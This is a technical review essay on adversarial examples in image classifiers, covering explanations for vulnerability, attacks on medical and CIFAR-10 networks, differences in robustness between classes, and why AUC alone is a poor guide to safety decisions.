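These calculations are relevant to a long-running dispute about why adversarial examples exist. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed them to linearity combined with large numbers of pixels. If a linear score has weights of average size *m* and the image has *n* values, an L∞ attacker can move the score by *ε* × *m* × *n*. For a CIFAR-10 image and a budget of 8/255, that is about 96*m*, although each change contributes little. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness.

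"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports a test of logistic regression, a linear classifier, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits, which would correspond to an AUC of about 0.999 if the scores for the two digits followed bell curves of equal width. When an attack could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the range from black to white, the error rate rose to 99%. The paper compares such classifiers to a "Potemkin village" that works on natural data but fails at points that rarely occur there.

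Tanay and Griffin object that the score an attacker must overcome also grows with the image. If *n* doubles and the images and weights are otherwise similar, *w*·*x* doubles along with the attacker's contribution. They enlarged the digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, added a little noise, and trained a support vector machine, another linear classifier, on each size. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the digits took an L2 change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. The typical change per pixel was about 0.16 in both cases, so the attack was no less visible in images with fifty times as many pixels.

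They also constructed a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learns to use only the right half. To move a black image across the boundary, an attacker has to turn its right half grey and then white, and by then it belongs to the other class.

A large number of pixels isn't enough by itself to make a problem easy to attack. As in the earlier example with 100 features, an L∞ attacker can erase a class difference that consists of a small shift in every feature. Dan and colleagues compare such a problem with one that is equally easy without an attack but has the whole difference in a single feature. With 3,072 features, each with a standard deviation of 1, class centres at 0.108 and −0.108 in every feature are about as far apart as centres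 at 6 and −6 in just one. Under an L∞ budget of 0.108, no classifier can beat chance on the first problem, while the best classifier for the second errs about twice in a billion cases.

The usual signal-to-noise ratio measures how far apart two classes are relative to their spread. Dan and colleagues conclude that it doesn't describe how hard a problem is under attack. They define an adversarial ratio, which measures the separation that remains after the attacker moves the two class centres as close together as the budget allows.

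### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin begin their explanation with the fact that real images occupy only a thin part of the space of all possible pixel values. A decision boundary has to pass between the classes, but it also extends into regions with no real images. If the boundary tilts along a direction in which images hardly vary, almost every image stays on its original side, but the boundary moves much closer to the images.

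A classifier's tilt is the angle between its weights and the line joining the average images of the two classes. In the example with two features, the weights (1, 10) are tilted by 84 degrees, which puts the average image 0.1 from the boundary, compared with 1 for the untilted weights.

Tilting the boundary by a large angle can change very few labels. Tanay and Griffin consider a direction with a millionth of the variance of the main one. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees along it changes the labels of only 0.2% of images, although the average image of each class is then about six times closer to the boundary. If a direction has no variance, the tilt can approach a right angle without changing any labels.

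They attribute the tilt of a trained classifier to overfitting, in which a model fits accidents of its training data. In the black-and-white problem, they replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, so no rule could achieve an error rate below 2.5% on new data. A classifier with regularisation, a setting that discourages large weights, misclassified a few training images and tilted by about 3 degrees. Without regularisation, the classifier fitted every training image, including the random ones, and tilted by 87 degrees. Barely visible changes to an image could then fool it.

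On the 3s and 7s, weakening the regularisation increased the tilt from 4 to 83 degrees. The error rate on new digits was lowest at an intermediate tilt, so some tilt is useful. This fits Kumano's result that the best weights under attack also solve a regularised problem, in which the budget determines how strong the regularisation should be.

Regularisation helps only if it acts on the pixels. Tanay and Griffin trained a classifier on data rescaled so that all directions had equal variance, a common preparatory step. Its test error was 1.5%, lower than that of the classifier that took a change of 4.6 to fool. But rescaling had magnified directions in which the digits barely varied, and the distance from an image to its adversarial example fell to around 10⁻¹⁸.

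They suspect that something similar happens in deep networks, but they offer no direct evidence and say that nobody yet knows how to regularise such networks effectively.

### Accurate networks that withstand noise

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues give evidence from trained networks in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*. They split three data sets into two-class problems, trained a separate convolutional network on each problem, and searched for an adversarial example near every image. Whenever they found one, they also tried 2,000 random changes to the same image, with sizes up to a fixed multiple of the attack's size. The table gives medians for the test images, across the problems that pair each class with the next.

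| | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.8% | 99.4% | 98.5% |
| Images that the attack can flip | 90.0% | 53.0% | 77.0% |
| Of these, flipped by noise up to 2 times as large | 0.17% | 0.09% | 0.36% |
| By noise up to 5 times as large | 2.6% | 13.4% | 5.1% |
| By noise up to 10 times as large | 40.6% | 57.4% | 36.1% |

The contrast is even greater for larger images. An attack could change the prediction of ResNet50, a standard network, on 94% of ImageNet images. Random noise up to ten times as large changed the prediction on only 2.5% of the images vulnerable to the attack.

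Random noise spreads its change over thousands of directions, nearly all of them irrelevant to the label. Sutton and colleagues prove that the chance of randomly crossing a flat boundary falls exponentially with the number of dimensions. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, so noise up to five times as large as the attack would have to land about 11 standard deviations out in one particular direction to cross such a boundary, which would almost never happen in 2,000 samples. In the experiment, noise of this size changed the predicted label of 2.6% of the images, so either the boundaries curve or the attack missed some smaller changes that would also have crossed them.

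The result weakens the evidence from Agarwal and colleagues, who found that noise made a network confuse similar traffic signs. Sutton and colleagues also used German traffic signs, and noise twice as large as a successful attack left the classification of more than 99% of the attackable images unchanged. The theory even suggests that a clear gap between the images and the boundary helps hide such weaknesses, since noise easily exposes a boundary close to typical images. Training on noisy images lowered accuracy a lot and barely reduced the attack's success.

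These percentages are the share of images for which an attack worked, not robust accuracies at one stated budget. They also describe whole two-class problems. They show that high accuracy and easy attacks occur together in practice, but not whether the less separable classes are even easier to attack.

### What contrived examples leave open

Two different quantities can still be correlated, as height and weight are. AUC and attackability might well be related in the networks that people actually use, because nobody edits those networks around their test images and training doesn't set weights at random. All the classes of a network share most of its layers. If a small change to the pixels can move the scores of every class by about the same amount, the classes with small margins should be easier to attack.

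Sutton and colleagues' figures are consistent with the boundary argument. The attack flips the most images on CIFAR-10, where accuracy is lowest, and the fewest on Fashion-MNIST, where accuracy is highest. The traffic signs are in between on both measures. However, three data sets with different kinds of images can't prove much.

Theoretical work also links separation to robustness, though here too separation means the distance between classes, not AUC. Xiong and colleagues describe a method that selects training examples to increase this distance, which makes non-parametric classifiers, such as those that copy the label of the nearest training image, more robust. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) considers classes that a linear boundary can separate with just enough room to withstand the attack. Finding a boundary that withstands the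 attack may take a number of examples proportional to the number of features, even when finding an accurate one takes fewer. If the classes are slightly farther apart, the number of examples needed no longer depends on the number of features.

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, argue that accuracy and vulnerability have a common source in trained networks. They identified the directions in image space along which a network's decision boundaries curve most. The network could often classify nearly as well as before when they kept only a fairly small number of these directions and deleted everything else from the images. Attacks exploited the same directions. An attack confined to directions that hardly affected classification needed much larger changes to the image.

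They also dispute that overfitting is to blame. Along the most vulnerable directions, the networks did almost equally well on training and test images, and overfitting appeared mainly along less important directions. The faint but reliable feature explains this better than a boundary tilted to fit noise in the training data. Tanay and Griffin's account allows for both, but they guessed that overfitting was the cause in deep networks.

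If Jetley and colleagues are right that "predictive power and adversarial vulnerability are intertwined", AUC and attackability are probably related, but the direction isn't obvious. A class that a network recognises by one strong, consistent pattern could have an excellent AUC and be easy to attack, because the attacker only has to add or remove that pattern. A class with a poor AUC might depend on many weak cues that are harder to fake. But the small margins of poorly separated classes might matter more than these differences and make those classes easier to attack.

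None of these possibilities contradicts the mathematics, so whether a low per-class AUC predicts easy attacks is an empirical question. Testing it requires attacking different classes of the same trained network under a stated norm and budget. The count of successful attacks should exclude images that the network misclassified before the attack, since a class with a low AUC may have many of them.

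## What attacks on real image classifiers show

An attack can reduce a classifier's AUC from a high value to zero, and the clearest demonstrations come from medicine. Evidence comparing classes within one network is less direct because the experiments measure accuracy rather than AUC.

### Three medical classifiers

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, chose three tasks on which neural networks had already done well: finding diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, pneumothorax in chest X-rays, and melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. For each task, they further trained a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, on public medical images.

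Both attacks used PGD for 20 steps with an L∞ budget of 0.02, which is about 5/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The white-box attack used the network's own gradients. For the attack the paper calls black-box, the images were altered using a second network with the same architecture but separate training, then shown to the first. NIST would probably call this a gray-box attack, since the attacker knows the architecture.

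They also tried adversarial patches. A patch is a small picture, optimised on the whole training set, that pushes the network towards a chosen answer wherever someone pastes it. As a control, they pasted in ordinary medical images at the same scale.

| Test images | Retina: accuracy | Retina: AUC | Chest: accuracy | Chest: AUC | Skin: accuracy | Skin: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 0.910 | 94.9% | 0.937 | 87.6% | 0.858 |
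| PGD, white-box | 0.0% | 0.000 | 0.0% | 0.000 | 0.0% | 0.000 |
| PGD, black-box | 0.01% | 0.002 | 15.1% | 0.014 | 37.9% | 0.071 |
| Patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0.000 | 0.0% | 0.000 | 0.0% | 0.000 |
| Patch, black-box | 3.9% | 0.000 | 9.7% | 0.004 | 1.4% | 0.000 |
| Ordinary image as patch | 78.5% | 0.828 | 92.1% | 0.539 | 67.5% | 0.482 |

PGD needs a new perturbation for every image, so the attacker must have access to the digital file. The same patch works on any image, and Finlayson and colleagues suggest that someone could fix one to a camera lens. They think fraud is the most likely motive. For example, a dermatologist paid for each operation could alter photographs so that an insurer's classifier confirms the need for surgery.

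### Why the AUC falls to 0 and not to 0.5

PGD uses the true label of each image to push the score away from that label, so diseased images get low disease scores and healthy images get high ones. An AUC of 0.5 would instead mean that the attack had removed the information in the scores.

With two classes, if accuracy is 0%, the AUC must be 0. Every diseased image has a disease score below 0.5 and every healthy image has one above 0.5, so the healthy image has the higher score in every pair of one healthy and one diseased image. The networks' average confidence in these wrong labels was 100%, so the two groups' scores were at opposite ends of the scale.

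Reversing the scores would give a perfect AUC, but that doesn't help the defender. The reversed order exists only because the attacker knew the labels and altered every image. Suppose instead that the attacker alters a share *p* of the positives and the same share of the negatives, and that every altered image ends up on the wrong side of all images of the other class. Then only pairs of two unaltered images can still be in the right order, and

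attacked AUC = (1 − *p*)² × AUC on unaltered images

If an attacker alters one chest X-ray in ten, the AUC falls from 0.937 to 0.76. An AUC measured under attack is therefore hard to interpret unless the author says what share of the images the attacker altered.

The ordinary patches did bring the AUC close to 0.5 for chest X-rays and skin images. For the chest X-rays, the AUC was 0.539 while the accuracy was still 92.1%, which is possible only if one class is much larger than the other. Let *t* and *s* be the shares of diseased and healthy images, respectively, that were labelled correctly. Every correctly labelled diseased image scores higher than every correctly labelled healthy one, so the AUC is at least *t* × *s*. If the classes were equally large, an accuracy of 92.1% would imply an AUC of at least 0.84. For both reported figures to be right, the smaller class must have made up at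 most about 17% of the test images.

These patches covered part of the picture and also contained real evidence for another class, because Finlayson and colleagues took them from the images that the network assigned to the target class with the most confidence. With the same control, the AUC on retinal photographs was 0.828.

The black-box attack on the skin classifier left it with an accuracy of 37.9% and an AUC of 0.071. By the same inequality, the AUC would have been at least 0.14 if accuracy had been 37.9% on both classes. Accuracy must therefore have been at least 37.9% on one class and at most 19% on the other. Overall robust accuracy can fail to reveal a large difference between classes, even when there are only two.

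### Later medical tests

In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) attacked ResNet-50 classifiers for the same three tasks with a perturbation budget of only 1/255. On unaltered images, the classifiers' AUCs were 0.82 for retinas, 0.61 for chests and 0.79 for skin. PGD reduced the retina and chest AUCs to 0 and the skin AUC to 0.007.

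Their chest classifier was nearly as accurate as that of Finlayson and colleagues, at 94.0%, but its AUC was about a third lower. Both fell to zero under attack, so the higher AUC gave no protection at these budgets. But because every result was zero, we can't tell which classifier was easier to attack. The weaker fast gradient sign method left AUCs of 0.04, 0.01 and 0.21. The skin classifier kept the highest AUC, although the retina classifier had the highest before the attack. Three classifiers are too few to show a trend.

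Ma and colleagues also trained chest classifiers with two, three and four classes. Their accuracies on unaltered images were 94.0%, 90.0% and 84.3%. PGD with a tiny budget of 0.3/255 reduced these to 0.56%, 0.30% and 0.08%, so the classifiers with more classes were less accurate both before and during the attack. The paper reports only accuracy for this experiment, on the grounds that the AUC is defined for two classes. One-vs-rest AUCs would have shown whether the worst-separated class was also the first to fail.

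They attribute the vulnerability mainly to using networks that are too large for simple medical tasks, which makes the loss rise steeply around each image. They also found that a simple detector using the network's features could tell altered images from unaltered ones with an AUC above 0.98. The attacks targeted only the classifier, so this result doesn't show how well the detector would work against an attacker who was also trying to evade it.

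More recent medical tests show that the result depends on the data, the network and the measure. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255 to networks for several sets of small medical images. Some of the networks rely on nonrobust features, meaning patterns that help to predict the class but that a tiny change can alter. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies of the classes, was 0% on every data set. Adversarially trained networks kept much more:

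| Data set | Balanced accuracy, unaltered | Balanced accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST | 83.7% | 73.9% |
| PathMNIST | 76.1% | 57.5% |
| BreastMNIST | 74.8% | 64.8% |
| OrganSMNIST | 73.7% | 67.9% |
| OctMNIST | 72.6% | 59.0% |

PathMNIST has the second-best result on unaltered images but the worst under attack, so results on unaltered images are a poor guide to how these data sets rank under attack.

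Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, ran seven attacks on seven networks, with four medical data sets and five perturbation budgets. White-box attacks on convolutional networks succeeded on an average of 79.6% of chest X-rays and 99.5% of skin images. On transformers, they succeeded at least 99.5% of the time on every data set. Success rates hardly changed when the budget grew from 2/255 to 32/255, so Curl and colleagues conclude that attack success and perturbation size measure different things.

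A simpler explanation for the flat curve is that their networks had ImageNet weights and no training on the medical images, and they counted any wrong label after the attack as a success. A network that never learned the classes would get most labels wrong without any attack. For the same reason, the differences between data sets and architectures are weak evidence.

*Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) trains its networks on medical images from seven data sets. It averages the results over several attack strengths, so the averages can't show whether one network does better against weak attacks and another against strong ones. The tests use the fast gradient sign method and short runs of PGD. The paper describes them as stress testing and warns against treating them as a comprehensive assessment.

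### Weak classes in adversarially trained networks

Most work on individual classes uses CIFAR-10, where all ten classes have the same number of images. This work compares classes by accuracy, usually the share of a class's images that the classifier labels correctly. Accuracy and one-vs-rest AUC often rise and fall together, but the earlier examples show that a classifier can have perfect AUCs and poor accuracy.

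Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training, and attacked it with PGD at a budget of 8/255. With adversarial training, the network recognised 93% of unaltered automobiles and 67% of attacked ones. For cats, the figures were 65% and 17%. These come from the paper's summary. A table in the paper gives slightly different values for four classes, and from it we can also work out how many of the correctly classified images the attack flipped:

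| Class | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training | Correctly classified images that the attack flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% | 30% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% | 37% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% | 54% |
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% | 73% |

Even in the last column, which leaves out images the network got wrong before the attack, cats are more than twice as easy to flip as automobiles. The four classes are in the same order in every column. But Xu and colleagues chose these four because they had the highest and lowest errors, and the six classes in between might not keep the same order across columns.

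*Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (Tian, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) tested four kinds of adversarial training against five attacks, two of them black-box. In all 20 combinations, cat had the lowest robust accuracy and automobile the highest. Under the PGD attack, the model trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues correctly classified 25.3% of cats and 71.6% of automobiles.

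A weak attack can understate the gap in robust accuracy between classes. When Tian and colleagues replaced the fast gradient sign method with PGD, a stronger attack, robust accuracy fell by 16 points for cats and 10 for automobiles. They then changed the softmax temperature during the attack, which gives the attack a clearer gradient direction when the scores are close together. For one defence, this lowered robust accuracy from 47.9% to 23.0% for deer, but only from 79.3% to 71.8% for automobiles.

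There is some evidence that margins on ordinary images predict which classes are weak. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) scored the classes of 17 robust CIFAR-10 networks without attacking them. An image's score is proportional to the gap between the network's output for the true class and its next highest output, and is zero if the network misclassifies the image. They treat this score as a lower bound on the L2 change an attacker would need. Cat had the lowest average score in 13 networks, and dog had the lowest in the other four.

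We can compare this ranking with an attack, using Spearman's rank correlation. For *K* classes without ties it is

*ρ* = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*K*(*K*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a class's two ranks. A value of 1 means that the two orders are identical, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. Averaging Shah and colleagues' scores over the 17 networks gives the order automobile, truck, horse, ship, frog, airplane, bird, deer, dog, cat. Tian and colleagues' PGD results for Mądry's method give automobile, truck, airplane, ship, horse, frog, bird, dog, deer, cat. The squared differences add up to 16, so *ρ* is 1 − 96/990, or 0.90.

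This agreement is good support for the boundary argument, especially as the networks and the norms differ. But part of it reflects ordinary accuracy, because an image that the network gets wrong without any attack lowers both measures. The scores also measure margins, which an AUC doesn't.

*DAFA* (2024) reports that in adversarial training, classes that are closer on average to the other classes tend to have lower accuracy. It finds no such relationship between accuracy and how widely the images of a class are spread. This fits the view that overlap with neighbouring classes makes a class weak.

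### The dispute about ordinary training

If only adversarial training produced weak classes, we could learn little about attacks on an ordinary network from a low AUC. Xu and colleagues hold that the differences between classes are negligible in ordinary training. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports that ordinary networks also have these differences and that adversarial training makes them larger. In one of its experiments, the worst class was about 9 points below the average accuracy after ordinary training and about 30 points below it after adversarial training.

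The two papers differ mainly in how they describe the data. Xu and colleagues write that all classes have a similar error of around 7%, give or take 5 points, but their table lists errors of 11.3% for cats and 1.8% for automobiles, a ratio of about six to one. Tian and colleagues also find a gap between the best and worst classes after ordinary training, about a fifth as large as the gap after adversarial training.

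Ordinary networks do seem to have weak classes, but a strong attack can conceal them. When Benz and colleagues used a milder attack on an ordinary ResNet-56, its accuracy fell from 93.7% to 59.5%, and cat was the weakest class. Under attack, Xu and colleagues' ordinary network got every image of every class wrong. *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports a similar result for an ordinary network under 40 steps of PGD, where error was high and varied little between classes. It takes this as a sign of uniform vulnerability, but an attack that succeeds on every image can't show which classes are weaker.

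Xu and colleagues also offer a theory of why adversarial training widens the gap, and it turns out to be awkward for anyone who wants to use the AUC. They consider two bell curves, one wider than the other. Suppose the centres are at −2 and 2 on a line, with standard deviations of 1 and 2, and the attacker can move any point by 1. The best boundary without an attack differs from the best boundary under attack:

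| Boundary | Error, narrow class | Error, wide class | Error under attack, narrow class | Error under attack, wide class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best without an attack, at −0.34 | 4.9% | 12.1% | 25% | 25% |
| Best under attack, at 0.24 | 1.3% | 18.9% | 11% | 35% |

Adversarial training moves the boundary towards the wide class. This lowers the total error under attack but raises the error on the wide class. The AUC is 0.963 in both rows and for both classes, because a two-class problem has only one ranking and moving the boundary doesn't change it. In this model, the AUC can't show which class is weak or that the training changed anything.

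### Similar accuracy, different robustness

A class can also be easy to attack even when the network recognises it well. *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) illustrates this with three invented classes. The network classifies them with similar accuracy, but one lies much closer to a decision boundary than the others.

Bosman, Münz and colleagues, in *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions*, found the same in real networks that classify handwritten digits. They used formal verification, which proves that no change up to a given size can alter the network's label, so their results don't depend on the strength of a particular attack. For each of up to 100 correctly classified images per digit, they searched for the largest L∞ change that the network provably withstands. One network correctly classified between 96.8% and 99.0% of the test images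 of each digit, but the distributions of these largest changes still differed significantly for most pairs of digits.

Bosman and colleagues also found that one network can be more robust than another for some digits and less robust for others. Overall robustness depended on the budget. Two of the networks had nearly the same robust accuracy at a budget of 0.012, about 94%, but at 0.04 one had 40.4% and the other had 71.9%. The network with 40.4% was the more accurate of the two on ordinary digits.

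This seems to conflict with Benz and colleagues, who found that different architectures have very similar patterns of strong and weak classes on CIFAR-10 and attributed those patterns to the data. Shah and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their 17 networks. The digit networks were small, had no convolutional layers and were trained in the ordinary way, while Shah and colleagues looked only at networks built to resist attack. Digits may also be so easy to recognise that chance differences in training matter more than similarities between classes.

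Two experiments by Tian and colleagues show that a class's robustness can change a lot while its ordinary accuracy changes little. They noticed that the most robust cat pictures had plain white backgrounds, so they gave all 1,000 cats in the test set a white background. The network's accuracy on these cats rose from 71.0% to 74.2% without an attack, and from 26.2% to 40.3% under attack. In the other experiment, they gave handwritten digits coloured backgrounds. This had almost no effect on the accuracy of ordinary networks, but it changed which digits adversarially trained networks confused under attack.

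How easily a class can be attacked also depends on which similar classes the classifier has to consider, much as its one-vs-rest AUC depends on which classes make up the rest. In another test by Tian and colleagues, PGD made the network classify 200 cat images as dogs. When they removed the dog class and retrained the network, 119 of those images withstood the attack.

For these cats, the network's ordinary mistakes predict well which wrong classes it assigns under attack. Without an attack, it most often misclassified cats as dogs (88 of 1,000), followed by frogs (64), birds (43) and deer (38). Under attack, the order was dogs (254), frogs (139), deer (113) and birds (82). The rank correlation between the two sets of counts, over all nine wrong classes, is 0.95. This supports using pairwise measures, at least for guessing which class an untargeted attack will produce.

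Training can also narrow the gaps, but it usually lowers accuracy for some other classes. When Benz and colleagues gave more weight to low-accuracy classes during adversarial training, the robust accuracy of cats rose by about 7 points, while the average over all classes fell from 48.8% to 40.2%. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) reports large improvements for cat and deer, the two weakest classes in its tests, with a slight loss for some strong classes.

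### Out of a class or into it

So far, "weak" has meant that an attacker can easily push images out of a class. Sometimes the danger is instead that an attacker can push images into a class. Bosman and colleagues point out that it is far worse for a car to mistake a 130 km/h sign for a stop sign than to mistake it for a 120 km/h sign.

Medi, Grabinski and Keuper (2024), in *Towards Class-wise Robustness Analysis*, measure how many wrongly classified images end up in each class. Their class false positive score is

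images of other classes that receive this label / all misclassified images

If a network makes 100 mistakes and 30 of them are other animals or vehicles labelled "cat", the score for cat is 0.30. The scores of all classes add up to 1, so with ten classes the average is 0.10. The score measures how mistakes are distributed, not how many there are.

Medi and colleagues attacked several adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255. Deer was the most vulnerable source class, with the fewest correct classifications, but the networks misclassified more images as cats than as any other class. In targeted attacks on a ResNet-50 with a budget of 2/255, it was also easier to make the network classify images as cats than as deer.

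Their explanation is that pictures of cats vary a great deal, so the region the network labels "cat" has a complicated shape and is easy to reach from most other images. They don't test this directly. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) also finds that gaps in robustness are related to differences among source classes and among target classes, and its training method is designed to balance both. Bosman and colleagues found that the change needed to get a 9 classified as another digit differed significantly between many of the possible targets.

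The finding that deer is the weakest source class contradicts Xu, Benz, Tian and their colleagues, who all found that cat was. A bias towards "cat" in the network's scores could explain the difference. If the cat logit were raised by the same amount for every image, cats would be harder to push out of their class and other images would be easier to push into it. Some deer that were barely classified correctly would be classified as cats. The network would then misclassify fewer cats and mistake more other images for cats, which is the pattern that Medi and colleagues report.

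The shift does not change the one-vs-rest AUC of cat, because it leaves the images in the same order whether the evaluator ranks them by logit or by softmax score. A single AUC for "cat" is therefore compatible with cat images that are easy to attack, a cat label that is easy to reach, or some mixture of the two. To measure both, an evaluator has to report two numbers for each class.

### The missing comparison

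No published study appears to report both the one-vs-rest AUC of each class and the success of attacks on that class in the same network. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* comes closest. It reports one-vs-rest AUCs and AutoAttack results for the same medical data sets, but it averages the AUCs over the classes and gives the attack results only for each data set as a whole. The CIFAR-10 results make it plausible that images from classes with a low AUC are easier to push into another class, at least in adversarially trained networks, but nobody seems to have measured how strong the relationship is.

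Rank correlation would be a natural way to test the boundary argument. An evaluator would compute each class's AUC on one half of the test images, then attack the correctly classified images in the other half and record the share that the attack flips in each class. Using separate halves keeps a few odd images from affecting both rankings. If the boundary argument is right, the rank correlation *ρ* between the AUCs and these shares should be clearly negative.

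At an attack budget of 8/255, an ordinary network may misclassify every image in every class, which leaves no ranking of classes to compare. A budget that flips about half of the images would show the differences between classes better. The evaluator could also record the smallest successful change for each image, as Bosman and colleagues do in effect, and compare the medians across classes.

The same test should include rival predictors. If a class's plain accuracy predicts attacks as well as its AUC does, there is no reason to use the AUC to predict them. Each class's lowest pairwise AUC might be a better predictor than either. In a separate analysis of target classes, the evaluator would count how many images from other classes a targeted attack can move into each class, and correlate those counts with the AUCs. The two correlations could well have different signs.

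Ten classes are barely enough for such a test. With *K* = 10, *ρ* must be above about 0.65 or below about −0.65 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the test would usually miss a moderate relationship. Repeating the experiment with more networks would show whether the result depends on training, but it wouldn't add classes. Using the 43 classes of German traffic signs would lower the threshold to about 0.30, and using the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 would lower it to about 0.20.

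## Why safety decisions need more than AUC even without an attacker

A deployed system uses one threshold, so it has one true positive rate and one false positive rate, which together are its operating point. The AUC is an average over all thresholds, so you can't tell from it how many cases the system will miss or how many false alarms it will raise, even if nobody tampers with the images.

### Two classifiers with an AUC of 0.8

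Suppose two classifiers, P and Q, detect the same class. P gives 60% of the positives a higher score than any negative, but scores the other 40% just like negatives. Q gives 60% of the negatives a lower score than any positive, but scores the other 40% just like positives.

P's ROC curve goes straight up from (0, 0) to (0, 0.6) and then in a straight line to (1, 1), so the area under it is 0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.8. Q's curve rises in a straight line from (0, 0) to (0.4, 1) and then stays level, so the area under it is also 0.4/2 + 0.6 = 0.8.

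| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Positives caught at a 1% false positive rate | 60.4% | 2.5% |
| False positive rate needed to catch every positive | 100% | 40% |

P suits a user who can tolerate very few false alarms, while Q is better for one who needs to catch every positive case. Their ROC curves cross at a false positive rate of about 29%.

ROC curves often cross in practice. *Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) cites a comparison of several classifiers on ten data sets. Only one of the ten data sets had a single classifier whose curve was best throughout.

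### Rare cases and false alarms

The ROC curve doesn't depend on how common positives are, but the share of alarms that are true does. Suppose one image in 1,000 is positive, and a user runs P at a 1% false positive rate. In 100,000 images, P catches about 60 of the 100 positives and raises 999 false alarms, so about 6% of its alarms are true. If half the images were positive, about 98% of its alarms would be true at the same operating point.

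A 2024 competition run by the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) shows how much this matters for real images. Entrants looked for skin cancers in small pictures of individual lesions cropped from whole-body photographs, and could also use information such as the patient's age. *Automated triage of cancer-suspicious skin lesions with 3D total-body photography* (Kurtansky, Gillis and colleagues, 2025) analysed the results on a test set with 342 cancers among 370,704 lesions.

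The number of lesions a model flags for each cancer it finds cannot be calculated from its AUC. The winning model, with an AUC of 0.967, flagged about 51 lesions per cancer found at a threshold that caught 80% of the cancers, and 98 at a threshold that caught 90%. Some models with lower AUCs flagged fewer at the same detection rates, and the best figures in the competition were 42 and 89. Flagging 51 lesions per cancer may still be useful, since a doctor who examined every lesion would look at more than a thousand for each cancer.

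Prevalence also affects what a score means. Developers often train medical models on data that is more balanced than the data the models are used on. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by multiplying the odds implied by a score by the odds of the positive class in use, then dividing by the odds of that class in the development data. If half of the development images were positive, a well-calibrated score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. If only one image in 1,000 is positive in use, the odds become 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%.

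The correction assumes that only the mix of classes has changed, not how the images within each class look. In a two-class problem it doesn't change the order of the scores, so a user who skipped it would get the same AUC but overestimate the risk a hundredfold.

### The costs of different mistakes

A car that misses a stop sign may drive into crossing traffic, while a car that sees one where there is none brakes for no reason. Both mistakes are dangerous, but not equally so. Ratigan and Cowen (2025), in *The VOROS*, write the expected cost of an operating point as

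cost of a false alarm × negatives × false positive rate + cost of a miss × positives × (1 − true positive rate)

This table applies the formula to P and Q for 100,000 images, 100 of them positive. A false alarm counts as one unit of loss, and each classifier uses the threshold that minimizes its loss.

| Cost of one miss | Lowest total cost, P | Lowest total cost, Q |
|---|---|---|
| 100 false alarms | 4,000 | 10,000 (by never raising an alarm) |
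| 999 false alarms | 39,960 | 39,960 |
| 10,000 false alarms | 99,900 (by always raising an alarm) | 39,960 |

P is the better choice if a miss is less than 999 times as bad as a false alarm, and Q is better if a miss is more than 999 times as bad. Their AUCs are equal, so comparing them doesn't help with the choice.

Users face a similar decision when they set the threshold of a single model. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* tests a commercial system on 257,671 Danish mammograms at two thresholds. One matches the sensitivity (the true positive rate) of the first radiologist to read each image, and the other matches that radiologist's specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared). At one threshold the system found 63.7% of the cancers with a specificity of 96.5%, and at the other it found 58.6% with a specificity of 97.8%. From these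 figures, the lower threshold finds roughly 100 more cancers and raises about 3,300 more false alarms, so users have to decide whether finding one more cancer is worth some 30 more false alarms.

When a classifier has many classes, the harm from a miss also depends on which label the image receives instead. Suppose two traffic-sign classifiers each miss five of 100 stop signs. One labels the five as "yield", so the car at least slows down, and the other labels them as "priority road", so it doesn't. The one-vs-rest AUC for "stop" can be the same for both, because it uses only the scores for "stop". A table of true classes against predicted ones would show the difference.

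### Hand's objection and the reply

Often nobody knows the costs when choosing a model. Averaging over all thresholds then looks like a fair compromise, but Hand argues that it isn't. For each ratio between the two costs, some threshold gives the lowest total cost. An evaluator who is unsure of the ratio could give every possible ratio a weight and average the lowest costs. Hand proves that, for a curve without dents, this average equals

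2 × share of positives × share of negatives × (1 − AUC)

if the weights come from the classifier's own distribution of scores. Two classifiers with different scores therefore have AUCs that correspond to different assumptions about costs.

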